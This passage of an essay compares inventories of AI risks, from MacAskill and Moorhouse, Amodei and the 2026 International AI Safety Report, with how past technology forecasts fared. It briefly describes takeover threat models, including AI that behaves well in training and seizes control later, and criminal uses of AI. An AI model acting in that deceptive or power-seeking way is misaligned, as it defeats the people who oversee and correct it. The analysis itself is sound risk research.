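The incentives of those who had to act therefore seem to have mattered more than their number. A bank lost money if it ignored the date problem, and DuPont could sell the substitutes for CFCs. But a government that gave up the bomb risked facing a rival that had kept one. The European Environment Agency likewise finds that societies have limited ability to prevent disasters, especially when powerful economic and political interests oppose action. The same conflict arose at Meta, whose own researchers reported harms from features that kept people on its apps.

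Having years to respond also helped. Thirteen years passed between the ozone warning and the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty's first version was too weak to stop chlorine from building up. Programmers had nearly three decades after Bemer's article and left most of the work to the last five years, but they knew their exact deadline.

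## Present lists of the problems of an intelligence explosion

Nobody can yet check the present lists of the problems of an intelligence explosion, because nearly everything on them lies in the future. But it is possible to check how much writers in the 1920s foresaw of the following century, and the first lists of the problems of modern AI are also old enough to compare with events.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's ten headings

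MacAskill and Moorhouse published their inventory in March 2025. It has nine named headings and a tenth for whatever they had not thought of.

| Heading | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with harmful goals behave well in training and seize control later |
| Destructive technologies | Engineered diseases, drone swarms, much larger nuclear arsenals, machines that build things atom by atom |
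| Concentration of power | A leader replaces soldiers and officials with obedient AI |
| Value lock-in | A regime uses AI to keep its values unchanged for centuries |
| AI agents and digital minds | Nobody knows who is liable for an agent's actions, or whether AI systems deserve rights |
| Space governance | The first country or company to reach valuable resources keeps them |
| Competitive pressures | Countries that neglect safety overtake careful ones |
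| Epistemic disruption | AI persuades people of falsehoods, or people stop listening to good arguments |
| Abundance | Enormous new wealth goes to a few people |
| Unknown unknowns | New ideas change what counts as a problem |

The argument about power is one of the most convincing. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse an order or change sides. If obedient AI systems did those jobs, the dictator could manage without these people. Past forecasters did well with this kind of reasoning, in which someone uses a new tool to pursue an old goal.

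The argument about space depends on a longer chain of assumptions. The first settlers of other star systems can keep them forever only if someone builds probes that can start an industry from almost nothing, the probes leave before countries agree on rules, and the settlers can hold what they reach against later arrivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse think defenders would have the advantage, but they know of no standard discussion of the question.

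The grey goo scare, which has been a false alarm for forty years, is about machines that build things atom by atom. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some machines of this kind must be possible because living cells already assemble molecules precisely, but that was equally true in 1986, when Drexler published *Engines of Creation*.

### Two inventories from 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines that a country of 50 million people suddenly appears, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to act ten times as fast as everyone else. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about and gives five answers: the country might have hostile goals, terrorists might use it, a dictator or company might use it to seize power, it might wreck the economy just by competing, and rapid change might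 have indirect effects. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings.

A month later came the second edition of an official survey that governments had requested at a 2023 summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drew on more than 100 experts and on advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. They cover eight risks:

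- AI-generated content and crime
- manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- unreliable systems
- loss of control
- effects on jobs
- loss of human autonomy

The table compares how prominently the three inventories treat some of these problems.

| Problem | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Amodei | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beyond human control | Own heading | Own heading | Own heading |
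| Biological weapons | Part of a heading | Part of a heading | Own heading |
| A small group seizing power | Own heading | Own heading | No heading |
| Loss of jobs | Part of a heading | Part of a heading | Own heading |
| Cyberattacks | No heading | No heading | Own heading |
| Emotional dependence on AI | No heading | Part of a heading | Part of a heading |
| Rights and welfare of AI systems | Part of a heading | No heading | No heading |
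| Space | Own heading | No heading | No heading |

The lists' agreement on loss of control and biological weapons is weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors belong to overlapping groups. For example, two members of Bengio's writing group work at Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's inventory.

The differences mostly reflect what each author set out to do. Bengio and colleagues wanted evidence that policymakers could use now, so they cover scams and leave out asteroids. Their omission of power grabs is harder to explain. India's technology minister mentions concentration of power in a foreword, but the survey has no section on it. Governments originally requested the survey, so it may be a poor source of warnings about governments, even though its writers had full control of the text.

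The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The second edition omits these subjects to concentrate on newer dangers, partly because a United Nations panel was going to study the wider effects of AI. This is a sensible division of labour, but a minister who reads only the second edition will miss several problems that already exist.

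None of the three inventories has a heading for how AI companies will make their money. Earlier forecasters also left this out, so they missed the power of radio sponsors and the effects of feeds ranked to hold attention. Amodei comes closest when he warns that a lot could go wrong through "normal business incentives and nominally consensual transactions", and gives addiction to AI as an example.

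### What three writers foresaw around 1925

MacAskill and Moorhouse call many challenges of the past century "not even close to foreseeable", and the only evidence they cite is Arb's study of three science-fiction writers, who wrote decades into that century. People who wrote about the future in the 1920s provide a more direct test.

In 1924, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published *Daedalus, or Science and the Future*, Bertrand Russell replied with *Icarus, or the Future of Science*, and Winston Churchill published the essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" shortly before he became Chancellor of the Exchequer. Churchill's later essay, "Fifty Years Hence", is from 1931, a little late for a test of what people could foresee in 1925. All three men were prominent at the time, so their work meets the first rule for choosing documents. The table scores their main claims about society.

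| Author | Claim | What came | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churchill, 1924 | One small bomb may destroy a town | Hiroshima, 1945 | Foreseen |
| Churchill, 1924 | Pilotless aircraft may carry explosives to cities | German flying bombs in 1944, and drones today | Foreseen |
| Churchill, 1924 | Armies may spread disease among people, animals and crops | Japan spread plague in China, but most states never used their germ weapons | Partly foreseen |
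| Russell, 1924 | Science will strengthen groups that already hold power | One-party states used radio, files and modern policing to control whole populations | Foreseen |
| Russell, 1924 | Governments will sterilise the unfit, and eventually rebels | Germany sterilised about 400,000 people, mostly for supposed hereditary illness | Partly foreseen |
| Russell, 1924 | Governments will use hormones to make the poor obedient | They did not | False alarm |
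| Haldane, 1924 | Artificial wombs will separate sex from reproduction, beginning in 1951 | The contraceptive pill did much of this; no baby has grown in an artificial womb | Partly foreseen |
| Haldane, 1924 | Coal and oil will run short, and England will turn to wind | Britain gets about 30% of its electricity from wind, mainly because of climate change | Partly foreseen |
| Churchill, 1931 | Television telephones will make cities unnecessary | Video calls came, but cities kept growing | False alarm |

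Seven of the nine claims came true in some form, which is a good record for such distant forecasts. Churchill's are the most impressive. He asked whether "a bomb no bigger than an orange" might have the force of a thousand tons of explosive. The Hiroshima bomb weighed more than four tons and had the force of about 15,000 tons of explosive. Haldane, the only scientist of the three, wrote that he did not much believe in the commercial possibility of atomic power.

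Haldane's forecast about artificial wombs also shows how an author's values can distort a list. According to The New World, he and other biologists of the 1920s had eugenic aims when they discussed artificial wombs. They welcomed women's freedom to have careers but feared that the "right kind of people" would then have too few children. They expected artificial wombs to solve this, and a novelist, Aldous Huxley, described how unpleasant the result might be.

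These scores measure precision, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is about recall. MacAskill and Moorhouse give three examples of major challenges that technology raised in the past century: nuclear weapons, environmental damage and industrial animal farming. Churchill foresaw nuclear weapons. Haldane worried that fuel would run out, but not that burning it would heat the planet. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had already calculated that effect in 1896, but he thought a warmer climate would be pleasant.

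None of the three writers foresaw industrial animal farming, and Churchill predicted almost the opposite. He wrote in 1931 that within fifty years people would escape "the absurdity of growing a whole chicken" by growing only the parts they eat. Farmers now raise and kill more than 70 billion chickens a year. The three also missed the digital computer, and with it the loss of privacy and the effects of social media.

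MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim therefore seems right about some challenges and too strong about others. An educated reader in 1925 could have learned from these short works that governments might soon be able to destroy cities with single bombs and control their people much more closely, but not when this would happen or what to do about it. Somebody else in 1925 may also have foreseen the challenges that these three missed. *Daedalus* and *Icarus* began the series *To-day and To-morrow*, which had more than 100 short books by 1931, and grading the whole series would be a much better test than grading the volumes that people still read.

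### Two early lists about AI

Twenty-six researchers, including Amodei, tried to list the ways people would use AI to do harm. Their report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), covers only deliberate attacks using technology that already existed in 2018 or was plausible within five years. It excludes mass unemployment and races between developers, though it describes both as real and urgent.

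*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) covered a narrower technology but more kinds of harm. It came out almost a year before ChatGPT and sorted 21 risks into six areas, from discrimination to environmental damage. The table shows how both lists score on some of the main problems they raised or could have raised.

| Problem | 2018 list | 2021 list | What came by December 2026 |
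|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Foreseen | Foreseen | Criminals and governments use AI to find flaws and write malicious code |
| Fraud | Foreseen | Foreseen | Criminals clone voices and faces and write convincing messages |
| Fakes and propaganda in elections | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen | Fakes are common, but none has clearly changed a result |
| Attacks with autonomous drones and robots | Partly foreseen | Outside its scope | Armies use them, while terrorists mostly steer their own drones |
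| Fake sexual images | Missed | Outside its scope | Mass abuse, mostly of women and girls |
| False medical and legal information | Outside its scope | Foreseen | Courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that AI invented |
| Harm to jobs | Outside its scope | Partly foreseen | Fewer openings for beginners in some occupations |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Outside its scope | Partly foreseen | A small share of a very large number of users |

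Brundage and colleagues described the mechanism of AI-assisted attacks very well. Criminals had to choose between sending a crude message to millions of people and spending days researching one victim. Brundage and colleagues argued that AI would remove this choice by making research on each victim take little effort. When they wrote, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. By the end of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, criminals and state-linked groups were actively using AI in attacks, and an AI agent had found 77% of the flaws in real software in one competition.

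Brundage and colleagues also suggested that a chatbot might eventually pose as another person on a video call. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video meeting with fake versions of his colleagues. The paper's five-year forecast period ended in February 2023, only three months after ChatGPT appeared. Much of the harm came later, so the forecast was somewhat early.

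Their fears about elections were less accurate. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which a party leader discussed how to rig the vote. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in a primary. Bengio and colleagues found, however, that manipulation with AI was not yet widespread, although in experiments AI-written text can be as persuasive as human writing. Brundage and colleagues correctly predicted that people would find it easier to deny real evidence. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was made with AI.

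Brundage and colleagues thought carefully about forged videos, but they imagined politicians as the victims. None of their scenarios involved fake sexual images, although people had begun posting such videos online in late 2017. In 2019, the company Deeptrace counted the fake videos it could find online and classified 96% as pornographic.

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues warned about greater inequality, worse jobs and damage to creative work. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment by late 2025, but some signs of falling demand for young workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Weidinger and colleagues' warning was more modest than most earlier forecasts about automation, and so far it has been more accurate.

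*Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) credits Weidinger and colleagues with a new category, harms that arise from the way people interact with a system. They reasoned that people who talk to a program that seems human will trust it too much and tell it private things. This largely explains how emotional dependence develops, but their main concern was misplaced trust, not loneliness or self-harm. AI companion apps now have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of them show more loneliness and less contact with other people. As with social media, it is hard to tell how much of this loneliness the apps cause, because people who are already lonely also choose them. Several families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers.

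Both lists did well, but they had an easier task than MacAskill and Moorhouse. Researchers had already built prototypes of many of the attacks that worried Brundage and colleagues. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which reproduces a later version of the 2021 list, marks stereotypes, offensive language and poor performance in some languages as already "observed". Ogburn's list of the effects of radio had the same advantage. These results are encouraging for lists that look a few years ahead, but much less so for a list that covers a century of progress.

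### Why the past record may be too kind

Past lists of problems usually covered one technology at a time, and people had years to correct them. If progress were ten times as fast, the 13 years between the first ozone warning and the Montreal Protocol would shrink to about 16 months. Many institutions cannot speed up that much. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators met to discuss the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' notice. During an intelligence explosion, as much new technology could appear in that month as now appears in ten.

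The lists would also go out of date faster. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By the end of the year, agents were often finishing tasks that take a day or more.

Several technologies arriving together would create problems that no single entry on these lists describes. Nine challenges can interact in 36 pairs, and in some pairs, addressing one challenge could make the other worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that giving AI systems more freedom might reduce their reasons to rebel but could also make a takeover easier. Amodei worries that governments might respond to AI-assisted terrorism by building a surveillance state.

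Forecasters have done best when they knew what the people involved wanted, but nobody knows what a very capable AI system would try to do. Amodei rejects the argument that such systems will inevitably seek power, because training has repeatedly produced behaviour that theorists did not expect. He still thinks the danger is real, because some of that unexpected behaviour could be destructive.

The record of false alarms may not apply to AI either. Forecasters wrongly predicted mass unemployment in the 1930s and the 1960s, and Simon argued that people would keep the work in which machines had the smallest advantage. Amodei replies that this reasoning may fail if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. The small cost of dealing with a human worker could then exceed the value of the work, and even people who kept their jobs might earn very little. His argument is sound if AI becomes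 that productive at nearly everything, including physical work. Until then, the failure of earlier predictions is still a good reason to doubt new predictions of mass unemployment.

### Why it may be too harsh

Present authors know that earlier lists were incomplete. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that theirs is too, and Amodei devotes the last part of his essay to indirect effects that are hard to anticipate. All three are more careful than Kahn and Wiener were in 1967. But acknowledging gaps does not fill them, and Fischhoff's research suggests that knowing about a bias does little to remove it.

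MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to become better forecasters than any person and to advise governments on the likely effects of policies. When they wrote in early 2025, expert human forecasters still outperformed the best language models, but the models have improved greatly since. Amodei hopes that people will use AI to anticipate and prevent indirect harms, though he says this is not guaranteed.

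Accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months, such as election results, would not show that an AI system can list the social problems of a technology nobody has built. In the 2022 tournament, there was almost no link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks. To get more evidence, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest training a model on texts in chronological order, so that it forecasts 2016 after reading only texts written by 2015, though they warn that this may be difficult. Researchers could also ask a model trained only on texts from before 1925 to list the problems of the following century. It would have no hindsight bias, provided its training data included no later texts.

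### A better list or a better response

MacAskill and Moorhouse think improving decision-making in general is especially promising, because it would help with many challenges at once, including those nobody has listed. They want governments to adopt AI tools that check claims and make forecasts, and to remove purchasing rules that would keep officials from using the best systems in a crisis. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar approach they call societal resilience, which includes stronger infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to unfamiliar threats.

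This agrees with Guston's idea of anticipatory governance and with Collingridge's advice to keep technologies easy to correct. It also fits the historical record, because lists have often named the right general problem but got the details wrong. An agency that could investigate new harms quickly would have been useful against fallout, smog and fake sexual images without anyone having to predict them.

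But some preparations have to be specific. To protect people from an engineered disease, a government needs to stockpile good masks and install germ-killing lights before an outbreak. Other opportunities may disappear before a general ability to respond would help. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last important space treaty has lasted nearly sixty years. They also argue that the United States and China could agree now to share the benefits of very advanced AI, because each would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. If they waited until one of them had won, the winner would have no reason to sign.

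MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore use their list to decide what can wait. They prioritize challenges that will arrive before AI can help with them, such as attempts to seize power, and opportunities that will close early. Drug discovery can mostly wait, because better AI will soon outdo anything researchers achieve without it today. Sorting problems this way requires only a rough idea of what is coming and in what order, which is less than past lists have usually tried to provide. But it still depends on timing, and the CIA's forecast of the Soviet bomb was off by almost four years even though it was made less than a year before the first test.
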